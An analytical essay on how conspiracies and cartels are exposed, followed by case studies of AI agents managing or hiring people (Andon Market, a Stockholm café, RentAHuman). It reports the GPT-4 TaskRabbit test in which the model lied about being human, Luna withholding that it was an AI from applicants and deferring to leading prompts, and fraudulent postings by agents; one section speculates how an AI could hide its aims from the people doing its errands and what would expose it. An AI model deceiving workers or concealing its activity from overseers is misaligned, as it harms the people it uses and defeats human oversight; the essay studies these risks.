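In February 1961 a federal judge in Philadelphia sentenced 44 executives of American electrical-equipment makers, including General Electric and Westinghouse, for fixing prices. Seven went to jail for 30 days, according to Time's *The Great Conspiracy*. Over seven years their companies had rigged the sale of about $7 billion of equipment, and the government said the scheme was nearly 25 years old. Executives met at conventions, in hotels and in one another's homes to agree on prices and decide whose turn it was to win a contract.

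One of their customers was the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. It became suspicious after receiving a series of almost identical bids and told the Justice Department, which began to investigate in 1959. Evidence was hard to get until that October, when four Ohio businessmen received jail sentences in another price-fixing case. Executives rarely went to prison for this offence, and the news frightened some of those under investigation into testifying in return for immunity.

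Nobody in the conspiracy had told TVA anything. The executives could hide their meetings, but to profit from the prices they had agreed on, they had to submit bids to customers, who could compare them.

Prosecutors never got enough evidence to charge the companies' top officials. Judge J. Cullen Ganey thought it would be "naive" to believe that these officials had not known about the scheme. General Electric pointed to its written rule telling staff to obey the antitrust laws. Time's *The Price Fixing Case* reports that convicted managers swore at later Senate hearings that the company's former president had encouraged the scheme and that its chairman had at least known of it. Both men denied this. When an order is given only in conversation, investigators have little evidence except the testimony of people who would like to blame their superiors.

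### Who the courts found guilty

In a 1993 article, the sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner used archival records to work out who had communicated with whom in three of these conspiracies, which covered switchgear, transformers and turbines. They then looked for what made a guilty verdict more likely. OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”* summarises the article.

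The switchgear and transformer conspiracies involved routine orders and largely needed little direction, with a buffer between senior executives and the managers who did the daily work. Turbine contracts were more complicated, and communication about them was more centralised. Theories of efficient organisation predict the opposite, because in a lawful business complex work tends to go better when decisions are spread out. Baker and Faulkner concluded that the need for secrecy had shaped these networks more than efficiency had.

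Dealing directly with many other conspirators did most to raise a participant's chance of a guilty verdict, probably because each of them could later testify against him. Taking part in either of the decentralised conspiracies also raised the chance, which is a little surprising, since a network without a centre has nobody whose confession would expose everyone. But the buffer in these conspiracies protected only the executives above it, and the managers below still had to deal with their competitors. In the turbine conspiracy, which had no such buffer, top executives were at greater risk. Middle managers were also more exposed.

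The effect of the network's shape is much less certain than that of a person's place in it. Baker and Faulkner had many individuals to compare but only three conspiracies, all from one industry and one investigation. Prosecutors may simply have had better witnesses for switchgear than for turbines. *Conspiracies as Structure and Perception* makes a similar objection to most research of this kind, that a network reconstructed from a single investigation cannot show what difference outside scrutiny made.

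The organisational theorist Brandy Aven used emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal, to compare how the same employees communicated on legitimate and illicit projects. In her early results, described in Science News (2011), they communicated on the illicit projects through a sparse network in which messages ran through a few central people. An investigator who found one of those people would have found most of the connections.

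### Why a militant leader asks for receipts

In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), Jacob Shapiro uses the principal-agent problem to explain why militant groups keep records of their crimes. Leaders usually want their money spent on violence that serves a political aim, but some members want to attack more people than the leaders think useful, and others keep some of the money. The leaders cannot see what distant members are doing, so they ask for reports, demand receipts and punish people who disobey. These controls produce documents and messages and require members to know more about one another, all of which can help governments find the leaders.

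A message from 1999 shows how ordinary this can look. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who then led the militant group Egyptian Islamic Jihad and later led al-Qaeda, wrote to a member in Yemen about a set of accounts. He complained that they were only a summary and gave no dates, and asked why the group had bought a new fax machine and what had happened to the two old ones. The journalist Alan Cullison found the message on a computer he bought in Kabul in late 2001, after the Taliban government fled the city, and published it in *The Atlantic* in 2004.

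Zawahiri asked what any manager would ask if he suspected that somebody was wasting money. A leader who trusted his members completely would not need to ask such questions, but a group that cannot advertise has more trouble recruiting people who share its goals than the Forest Service did.

Captured documents establish that some leaders accepted the risk of keeping records, but they cannot tell us how many did.

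### Cartels that kept minutes

Price-fixers have the same problem, since each company can gain by secretly undercutting the agreed price. Jaspers (2019), in *Strong by concealment?*, studied the files on 14 Dutch cartels fined by the competition authority and interviewed the officials who handled the cases. The cartels averaged eight member companies and lasted about five years. Members took some precautions, such as using code names, but they also kept minutes, client lists and records of one another's turnover.

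The secretary of one cartel said its meetings would have been unnecessary if everyone had stuck to the price list, but word had spread that companies often departed from it. Members of another cartel had divided up the country, so their sales staff had to know which customers to leave alone. When investigators raided the offices, they saw maps on the staff's desks showing how the country was divided.

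Secrecy also caused mistakes. One cartel used abbreviations for the towns whose contracts it was sharing out. When one company reported an offer using abbreviations the others could not identify, the companies exchanged 12 faxes to sort it out, which produced more paper than a plain message would have.

Jaspers thinks these cartels lasted mainly because they fitted easily into normal business. Competitors already had lawful reasons to meet, such as trade associations or, in one case, talks about transport safety. The members of one cartel jointly bought a bankrupt factory and had it dismantled so that nobody could use it to compete with them. The purchase could have looked like an ordinary investment to an outsider.

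We cannot tell from these files how common record-keeping is among cartels, because Jaspers chose cases with substantial proof, and a cartel is easier to prove if it kept minutes. The files are better evidence of why members wanted records despite the danger.

Suppose a cartel's members earn an extra $10 million a year in total by fixing prices. Without shared sales records, they lose $4 million of this by cheating one another with secret discounts. With records, they lose only $1 million, so the records are worth $3 million a year. If exposure would cost the members $50 million, keeping records pays as long as it adds less than 6 percentage points to the yearly chance of exposure. If the authorities raise the added risk to 10 points, a sensible cartel will stop keeping records. Investigators may then never find any, but the members will lose $3 million more a year to cheating. The law professor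 Neal Katyal defends conspiracy law partly on such grounds in *Conspiracy Theory* (Katyal, 2003), arguing that the law makes criminal groups less efficient as well as punishing them.

### A formula for leaks

Secrets can get out through people who talk as well as through records. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to calculate how long a secret can last. He wanted to show that supposed hoaxes, such as a faked Moon landing, would involve too many people to stay hidden.

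Suppose *N* people know a secret, and each has a small chance *p* of giving it away in any year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treats this as the yearly rate of exposure, so the chance *L* that the secret is out after *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out. One was PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The third was the FBI's use of unreliable forensic methods. In each case he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out.

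| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Yearly chance of a leak per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

If 1,000 people share a secret for ten years, the lowest of these rates gives about a 0.4% chance of a leak each year and a 4% chance over the whole period. The highest rate gives about 22% a year and 89% over the ten years. The formula is therefore of little use for a secret of this size unless somebody knows *p*, and Grimes's estimates of *p* differ by a factor of 60.

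The most serious criticism is that all three secrets came out. If ten of 100 similar secrets come out after six years, the true rate of exposure is about 1.8% a year. A researcher who knows only about those ten, and assumes as Grimes did that each had an even chance of coming out by then, will estimate 11.6%, more than six times the true rate.

Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks his other assumptions more than make up for it. For example, he counted the National Security Agency's entire staff as knowing about PRISM. If only 1,000 of them knew, each was about 30 times more likely to leak than he estimated. The two errors push in opposite directions, but nobody knows how large either is, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

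The formula also assumes that one leak is enough, but sometimes it isn't. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic failures, had first sent his superiors several hundred letters, which they ignored. People questioned the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until 1972. People also don't decide independently whether to talk. Once one electrical executive might testify, the others had more reason to seek immunity before it was too late.

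Grimes deliberately left discovery by outsiders out of his formula, but that is how the electrical conspiracy began to unravel, when TVA became suspicious without a leak. If only the 44 executives sentenced in Philadelphia had known about the conspiracy, the formula would put the chance of a leak over 25 years between 0.4% and 24%.

His argument about enormous hoaxes survives most of these objections. Even if the true value of *p* were ten times lower than his lowest estimate, a faked Moon landing known to all 411,000 people working for NASA at its peak would still have a 95% chance of coming out within 20 years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applies his lowest estimate to another set of very large supposed plots. But the formula is a poor guide to a secret that a dozen people share, and many real conspiracies are closer to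 that size.

### How much fraud stays hidden

To study more than the secrets that normally come out, researchers need an event that exposes some that would otherwise have stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and, in 2001, about a fifth of large American public companies. After the Enron scandal, these companies had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them closely.

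Dyck and his colleagues counted frauds that began before the scandal and came to light after it. Suppose, using invented figures, that fraud was equally common among Andersen's former clients and other companies, but came to light at 3% of the former clients and only 1% of the others. Ordinary scrutiny would then have caught at most a third of frauds, and less if some escaped even the closer examination. Dyck and his colleagues' best estimate from the real data was also one third, with a likely range of 24% to 45%. They infer that about one large public company in ten commits securities fraud in an average year.

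The comparison depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier studies support this, having found no difference in quality between Andersen's audits and those of other firms. A harder problem is that nearly all the cases were allegations that companies settled out of court. Suspicion of Andersen's clients might have led to more weak accusations as well as more discoveries, which would make hidden fraud look more common than it was. A 2014 draft by Dyck and colleagues also gave different estimates, that a quarter of fraud was detected and that one in seven companies committed it, but both versions imply that most corporate fraud goes undetected.

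In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the same three economists had earlier studied reported frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. No single group dominated in detecting them, and bodies that are supposed to catch fraud, such as auditors and the financial regulator, found fewer cases than one might expect. Employees, journalists and industry regulators found many of the rest. Employees came forward much more often in health care, where the law can reward a whistle-blower with part of the money the government recovers.

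This makes sense given what an employee risks. Someone who reports fraud may lose their job and struggle to find another in the same industry, while most of the benefit goes to shareholders or taxpayers. The electrical executives who testified had a stronger incentive, because prosecutors could offer to keep them out of jail. *High Prices and Low-Level Conspirators* describes how subordinates do much of the daily work of price-fixing. The people prosecutors can most easily persuade to talk may therefore also know the most about how a scheme operates.

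### What an AI could keep from its intermediaries

An AI system could try to hide what it was doing by giving each person one small task and no explanation. These people would not count towards *N* in Grimes's formula, because they would have no secret to reveal. But TVA's staff did not know the secret either, and they became suspicious by comparing bids. A bank, or a marketplace that screens the tasks AI agents post, could similarly notice a pattern that none of the people doing the work can see.

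The Dutch companies could sort out their abbreviations because they all knew what the messages were for. If the AI directed people who did not know the purpose of its messages, it would have to write more exact instructions and ask for more proof that they had followed them, which would leave more messages and photographs for an investigator to find.

Copies of one AI system might trust each other enough to do without the spending records that Zawahiri demanded. They would still have to pay the people they hired, and banks keep records of payments. The company running the AI may also keep its conversations. Zawahiri's message became public only because somebody sold a computer in Kabul, but companies could already hold much of an AI's correspondence, and a court can order them to produce it.

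## Andon Market: a shop whose manager is an AI

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by having them run real businesses, advertises that an AI manages its shop in San Francisco, whereas the price-fixers and militant leaders in the previous section hid who was giving the orders. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games. Luna, the manager, is an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models. In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee. The company believes no AI boss had done this before.

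The company that employs the staff put Luna in charge of them, so Luna did not have to win its authority by persuasion or deceit. Karnofsky, cited in the introduction, thought that an AI seeking power might do best by waiting for people to give it authority. Nobody suspects Luna of seeking power, but the shop offers some direct evidence of how people behave when their boss is software.

### Project Vend

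In 2025, before Andon Market, Andon Labs worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, a smaller experiment in which a Claude agent called Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Anthropic found that Claudius was good at tracking down suppliers. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. But it lost money. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and that it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

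A second phase, in late 2025, used newer models and better software for tracking customers and stock. Claudius also got an AI boss named Seymour Cash, according to IntuitionLabs. The project spread to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic still found Claudius worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) mentions that *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated an AI-run vending machine from Andon Labs in their office into giving away everything it stocked.

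Customers exploited these machines, but the worst they could do was take the stock. Luna also has employees, and the shop cannot open without them.

### What Luna decides

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop there and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It works through email, a phone line, the card and the shop's security cameras. The clerks do the physical work, such as restocking shelves and watching for thieves.

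Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. At the launch, the company promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and added "For now" (Fortune, 2026).

Accounts differ on how much Luna decides by itself. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input. When a tool breaks or Luna is unsure about strategy, it asks "the Board". A reporter from the news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, wrote that Luna still needs people to "rubber stamp" whatever it decides. The reporter may have had larger matters in mind, such as the dismissal, while the post's examples include an order for tinned seafood, which few people would review.

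At the till, however, Luna has almost complete control. Customers pick up a telephone, tell Luna what they are buying and then pay. In June John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. The clerk had no authority to take their cash or cards. They spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which left some unanswered, and the mugs arrived broken. A clerk in most shops could have sold them the mugs in a minute, but this one had no discretion over payments, so a fault in the principal stopped the intermediary from making the sale.

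### Hiring after one phone call

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. Some received an offer after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Luna turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse people and put off good candidates before they had read about the role. A language model's explanation of its own choices can be plausible without giving the real cause. Still, the reason makes sense for a system that had to staff a shop, and human recruiters also tend to leave a job's drawbacks until later.

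An applicant who did not ask was unaware, in the introduction's sense, of whom they would be serving. Once hired, they would soon find out, because the shop advertises its AI manager, and they could also complain to a human-run company. But someone hired for only an hour might finish the job without ever finding out.

Luna also tried to hire a painter for the shopfront and chose one in Afghanistan. The mistake probably came from a menu of locations on Yelp, the review site where it was searching, since Afghanistan is near the top of any alphabetical list of countries. The error was easy to catch because the painter could not do the job. A 15-minute call is unlikely to reveal a less obvious problem, such as a local applicant who is pleasant on the phone but will not turn up on time.

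The Forest Service recruited rangers very carefully so that it could worry less about them when it could not see them. Luna, by contrast, hired quickly and then had trouble supervising its staff. It does not seem to have learned from this. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that after the dismissal Luna recommended a replacement who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview appointment.

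### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before hiring the worker it later recommended dismissing. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. The worker was late to 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, the third late arrival would have come around the fourth shift.

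On one day when the worker was alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed's summary of an article in the technology publication The Decoder. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but 凤凰网's *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (2026) ("The truth about the first AI boss to fire an employee") reports that Luna also told the worker not to worry too much about being late.

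Barmann also reports that the worker asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then reversed its decision, but the worker bought them anyway. When the worker announced another trip while nobody else could watch the shop, Luna's reply included the word "STOP".

Andon Labs says the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for months has to save notes and look them up later. If the agent does not look up a rule, the rule has no effect on what it does.

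Luna could be strict about something it had just seen. When a security camera showed an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, Luna wrote a tougher rule on phones into the handbook, according to Claw Times, which cites an NBC News report. Luna may have treated lateness differently because a single image showed the phone use, while the lateness looked serious only when somebody added up several weeks of shifts.

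Andon Labs eventually intervened. The order of events below combines accounts from The Next Web, Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* and Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026).

| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Asked for "a deep memory search" for the rules, and whether the worker was "really the right fit" | Andon Labs |
| Told Luna that the worker had already received warnings | Andon Labs |
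| Recommended a formal warning | Luna |
| Prompted Luna to think again | Andon Labs |
| Recommended dismissal, preferably in a conversation | Luna |
| Reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker | Andon Labs |

"AI fires human" therefore overstates the AI's role. People raised the matter, asked again after the first answer and carried out the dismissal. Andon Labs admits that it "had to remind her to act".

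The wording of the prompts also matters, because someone who asks a manager whether an employee is "really the right fit" usually suspects that the answer is no, and language models can be too ready to agree with their users. Luna first recommended a formal warning, as set out in its own handbook, and proposed dismissal only after another prompt. The episode is therefore good evidence that Claude will recommend dismissing someone when its superiors seem to want that, but much weaker evidence that it would have done so based on the attendance record alone.

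Andon Labs replayed the situation with other AI models and reported that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated more. If the replays used the same prompts, the results don't show whether a model was using its own judgement or following a hint.

Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which retells Perrigo's article, says that the company's managers intervene only if the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. Tolerating a late employee is neither illegal nor unethical, but they intervened anyway. Luna was the principal in this shop for most purposes, but here it was more like a middle manager whose bosses had noticed a problem. A person also made the final decision, as EU rules would require for closing a driver's account on an app.

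Sources disagree about which model made the recommendation. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8, and the lab may have switched between them during those months. Both are older than the model now in the shop. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on 2 December, shows a screen on the counter that names Claude Fable 5.2. A newer model might check the handbook without a reminder. But the lapse probably also came partly from how the software around the model stores and retrieves its notes, which changing the model would not necessarily fix.

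### Clerks who know better

A clerk named Felix told *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, that it is "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. When Luna asks him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the request because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also asked him several times to pick up a built-in electrical cover, which it mistakes for a loose coaster in photographs of the floor. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when employees need time off.

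Felix understands the instruction and does not follow it, so this is resistance by the introduction's definition. But he is protecting the shop, and Luna itself objected when another employee wanted to leave it empty. The Spanish officials who suspended royal orders could make a similar defence, though they had to explain themselves in writing to the king's council. If Felix stays where he is without explaining why, Luna does not learn that the request was bad and may well make it again.

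The coaster also shows a limit of watching people through a camera. Luna has the photographs, but it cannot tell that it is wrong about the object unless someone bends down and touches it. A stricter manager relying on the same photographs might have recorded the clerk as repeatedly refusing to tidy the floor.

Sometimes the staff covered for Luna's mistakes. The day after the opening, Luna lost the rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and offered 999 of them for sale. Since Luna cannot carry anything, one of the clerks presumably put them on the shop floor. The instruction was silly, but following it did no harm and was probably less trouble than arguing.

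Another employee, who had worked there part-time from the start, told Pirate Wires that this was "the easiest job I've ever had" and that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not worried him. He thought his former colleague was unreliable and strange to work with, and he was more concerned that the shop was not making money.

Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* ("AI shop in San Francisco"), also describes the staff as content. Ynetnews, by contrast, reports that employees found working for an AI "nauseating" and "disgusting". They may have been other employees, or they may have been talking about AI bosses in general rather than their own shifts. The detailed accounts of daily work mostly suggest mild amusement, with little sign of fear or loyalty.

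### Eggs in Stockholm

In the spring of 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put another AI agent, Mona, in charge of it. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the lab's account of what followed. In the first week of stocking up, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff explained that they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff said the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches.

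The baristas began putting the odd purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame". A Soviet factory manager who knew that a plan was impossible had good reason to keep quiet and falsify the figures, whereas Mona's staff pointed out the odd purchases at once. Such honesty is extremely useful to a principal that has never seen the kitchen. It also did the baristas no harm, since the company that owned the café was happy to repeat their jokes in public. A barista who thought the manager might cut her hours would probably have been more careful about mocking it in front of customers.

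The shelf drew attention to Mona's role, which Andon Labs wasn't trying to hide, so it served as free advertising. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported in May that trade was good, but many customers might have come just to see a café run by an AI.

Mona later recruited a barista by posting the advertisement, reading the applications, interviewing candidates by phone and making the offer. Fortune reported this in June, and in August Pirate Wires mentioned the café as a current project.

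### The shop's losses

Luna had spent about $13,000 by the end of its first month, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. By mid-August its $100,000 was down to $61,200. SFGate's reporter wrote in September that about $60,000 was left, and found no other customers in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon.

Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson blamed the losses on lenient management and a lack of business sense, but leniency can explain only a little of them. When Felix spoke to *IEEE Spectrum*, he was an hour into his shift, and two people had come in and bought nothing. In a shop that quiet, opening 68 minutes late would lose very few sales. The SFGate reporter's explanation, that the shop has nothing useful to sell, seems more likely. The reporter added that sales fall far short of the cost of running the AI model.

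The size of the loss is hard to interpret because it depends heavily on which costs are included. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month would come to $37,500, nearly all of the money that had gone by August. A human shopkeeper would have paid the same rent, and many new shops lose money in their first months. Andon Labs did not open a second shop with a human manager and the same budget and instructions, so nobody can say how much of the loss is Luna's fault.

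The screen in KQED's December photograph also shows $26,247.21. If that is what remains of the budget, the shop was losing roughly $8,600 a month up to mid-August and has lost about $13,000 a month since mid-September. But the shop's monitors also display sales, so the figure could be something else.

### When nobody protects the staff

Andon Labs benefits from the attention. *Andon Labs*, a profile by Y Combinator, one of the company's investors, gives its aim as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage". In September the company opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run any business by itself. A story about the first AI to fire someone helps promote such a product, and the company chose which of Luna's conversations to publish. But it has also published many embarrassing ones, and the clerks gave reporters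 similar accounts of daily life in the shop. Those accounts deserve more trust than the claim that an AI had fired someone for the first time.

The staff are relaxed largely because of who employs them. In the warehouse example, a worker counted honestly only if the chance of detection, multiplied by the wage he stood to lose, was at least as large as the effort of counting. Luna's cameras and records gave it a good chance of noticing a late opening, but for months nothing happened to the worker responsible, and even certain detection deters nobody if there is no penalty. Ride-hailing drivers, who can lose their accounts, have accepted rides they thought unsafe. Felix can ignore a request because the worst likely result is that Luna asks again.

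For the same reason, we cannot learn from the shop whether people would refuse a harmful order from an AI manager. Luna asked for help with the rota and for the removal of an imaginary coaster. Petersson said that the lab would step in over anything illegal or unethical, so the clerks had little reason to think about whether they would have to resist. Someone who ignores a pointless request might obey a dangerous one that sounded more official, as many of Milgram's participants did.

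The evidence is better that people can be willing to work for an AI manager. Employees accepted jobs from one and kept working under its direction for months, even though it misplaced its own rules and misread its own photographs. They could put up with this because Andon Labs supplied the contract, the wages and someone to complain to. A business that used Pion could supply the same things, so an AI manager does not need its own legal standing if a company is willing to let it use the company's.

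Such a business could also easily get a harsher manager than Luna. The Next Web reports Petersson's view that the experiment did not show an AI to be more ruthless than a human boss, but The Star quotes his warning that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly. Even without a more ruthless model, the manager may be harsher. Luna was lenient largely because nothing reminded it of the handbook, and ordinary timekeeping software can send a message after three late arrivals in 30 days. With that reminder, Luna might have recommended a formal warning within the worker's first few weeks. Whether the worker was then dismissed would depend on how carefully somebody at the company read the recommendation.

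## RentAHuman: a marketplace where AI agents hire people

The clerks at Andon Market had contracts with Andon Labs and worked under the same AI manager for months. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, an AI agent can hire a stranger for a ten-minute errand and never deal with that person again. Both AI agents and people post tasks on the site, although it advertises itself as a place where software hires people. A worker often cannot tell whether a person or a program is offering the job.

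### The TaskRabbit test

An AI model had already recruited a human helper in 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. During the test, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out, so it asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said no and claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer to the CAPTCHA.

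A tester suggested using TaskRabbit. GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a tester operated the site for it and relayed the messages. GPT-4 came up with the excuse itself. The test therefore showed that the model would deceive a worker to finish a task, but not that it could find and hire one unaided.

### From request to payment

A developer can connect an AI agent to RentAHuman without needing a tester to operate the website. The connection uses either an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI models use outside software. According to Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, the agent searches people's profiles by location and hourly rate. It can message one of them directly or post a "bounty", the site's word for an advertised task, and choose among the applicants.

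The requester decides in advance what proof the worker must send, often a photo that records the time or place. The site holds the payment in escrow until the requester approves the proof. An agent can check the proof and release the payment itself.

The ways RentAHuman pays workers have changed. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported at the launch that workers received stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency. By March they could also be paid through the payment company Stripe. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a July commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up, reports that payments ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers. The site also told him that its bounties were not available in his country. Relying on banks excludes some of the people who most need the work.

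It can be unclear whether an AI or a person is doing the hiring. In one job from the autumn, someone earned $70 for standing in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". According to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) ("The platform where AI agents can hire people"), the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler had posted the task as part of an art project.

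### Many profiles and few jobs

The software engineer Alexander Liteplo built the site in a day and a half and launched it on 1 February with his co-founder, Patricia Tani. About 130 people had offered their services by the next morning.

| When in 2026 | Registered profiles |
|---|---|
| Mid-February | 539,000 |
| 11 March | More than 590,000 |
| July | More than 776,000 |
| 3 December | More than 787,000 |

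About two-thirds of the profiles on the site in December therefore dated from its first two weeks, when it was in the news. Between July and December the total rose by less than 2%. Creating a profile is free, so these figures measure curiosity at least as much as willingness to work.

The number of jobs is much smaller and harder to establish. Becher counted 11,300 active bounties in March, or one for about every 50 workers, and Tani said that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Semafor had mentioned more than 11,000 job ads in February. These totals probably count places for workers, not separate postings. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded every public posting on 20 February, when the homepage displayed a total of 12,049 bounties. They found 303 postings, which together had room for exactly 12,049 workers. A single posting that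 offers 500 people a dollar each to follow a social media account would count as 500 bounties. There were nearly 1,800 registered profiles for each posting.

Few of those places were filled. Mehta and Deshkumar give inconsistent figures, 0.8% in a table and 2.4% (295 places) in their text. Becher cites a *Wired* reporter who cut his rate to $5 an hour and still heard nothing from any AI agent.

Y Combinator's profile of Liteplo's company, *RentAHuman*, mentions $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue two weeks after the launch. That revenue could have come without many jobs, because the site charges workers $9.99 a month for a verified account, and 2,000 subscriptions would bring in about $20,000. The company has since used the site to collect data for AI and robotics firms and to staff a laundromat managed by an AI. In December its homepage still showed the number of profiles but not the number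 of jobs posted or completed.

### The postings of February

Mehta and Deshkumar estimated how many postings came from software by using the identifying code the site gave each requester, which depended on how the requester had connected. Of the 303 postings, 204 came through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The 99 API and MCP postings make up the "programmatic" share, 32.7%. That share was about 39% in the first five days of the data and 24% after that, so early enthusiasts trying out software account for part of it.

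A person can also post through the API, so the researchers looked for signs of automation. The median gap between programmatic postings was four minutes, compared with 34 minutes for postings made on the website. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, including "Claude". Some postings gave workers an address for their results that works only on the requester's computer, a mistake that a program is more likely to make than a person.

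This is convincing evidence that software posted the tasks, but much weaker evidence that an AI was making decisions, because an ordinary script can post twenty tasks in ten minutes from a list that a person wrote in advance.

The researchers then each read all 303 postings and independently marked those that looked like abuse. They disagreed about 24 and settled these by discussion. They report an agreement score of 0.86, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Given how rarely they found abuse, 24 disagreements would give a score nearer 0.7, which is still respectable.

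They sorted the abuse into six groups:

- Twelve postings asked workers to gather or check information about places or people.
- Eight asked for new accounts on other websites, in some cases in bulk.
- Five paid for social media activity such as follows.
- Five wanted people to sign up for financial services through referral links.
- Four sought someone to pose as another person at work.
- One asked for help with login codes.

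Some of this is plainly fraud. The first group is more doubtful, since seven of the twelve postings asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Another, which both researchers marked independently, asked for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold drink. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes more of this posting, which the AI agent wrote on behalf of "my human David", who wanted a Pepsi. But a posting in the same group that asked workers to track down a named person in San Francisco and approach them is harder to explain innocently.

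Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules that looked for suspicious wording and for offers of many places at low pay. By the researchers' count, 51 of the 52 postings the rules flagged were abuse. However, their six groups contain only 35 cases, and they do not explain the difference. If 35 is the right number, about a third of the flags were false alarms. They also tested the rules on the same postings they had labelled before writing them, which makes any rule look good. They saw no sign that the site screened postings at the time, and the result supports their modest conclusion that basic screening would have caught the crudest abuse. It does not show how well the rules would work on new postings.

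### What workers had to prove

A requester who cannot visit the place has to rely on what the worker sends back. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, studied what proof requesters demand, using 980 RentAHuman listings collected on 31 May and one listing from a smaller marketplace. Removing advertisements and offers of services left 779 tasks, more than half of them already cancelled. Two coders read each one, and a third resolved their disagreements.

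| What the listing asked for | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 58% |
| Action in the physical world | 49% |
| A photo | 37% |
| Proof of identity | 31% |
| A video | 27% |
| Use of the worker's account on another service | 24% |
| Work or evidence on several occasions | 19% |
| A public post | 16% |
| Proof of location | 11% |
| A receipt or other financial proof | 10% |

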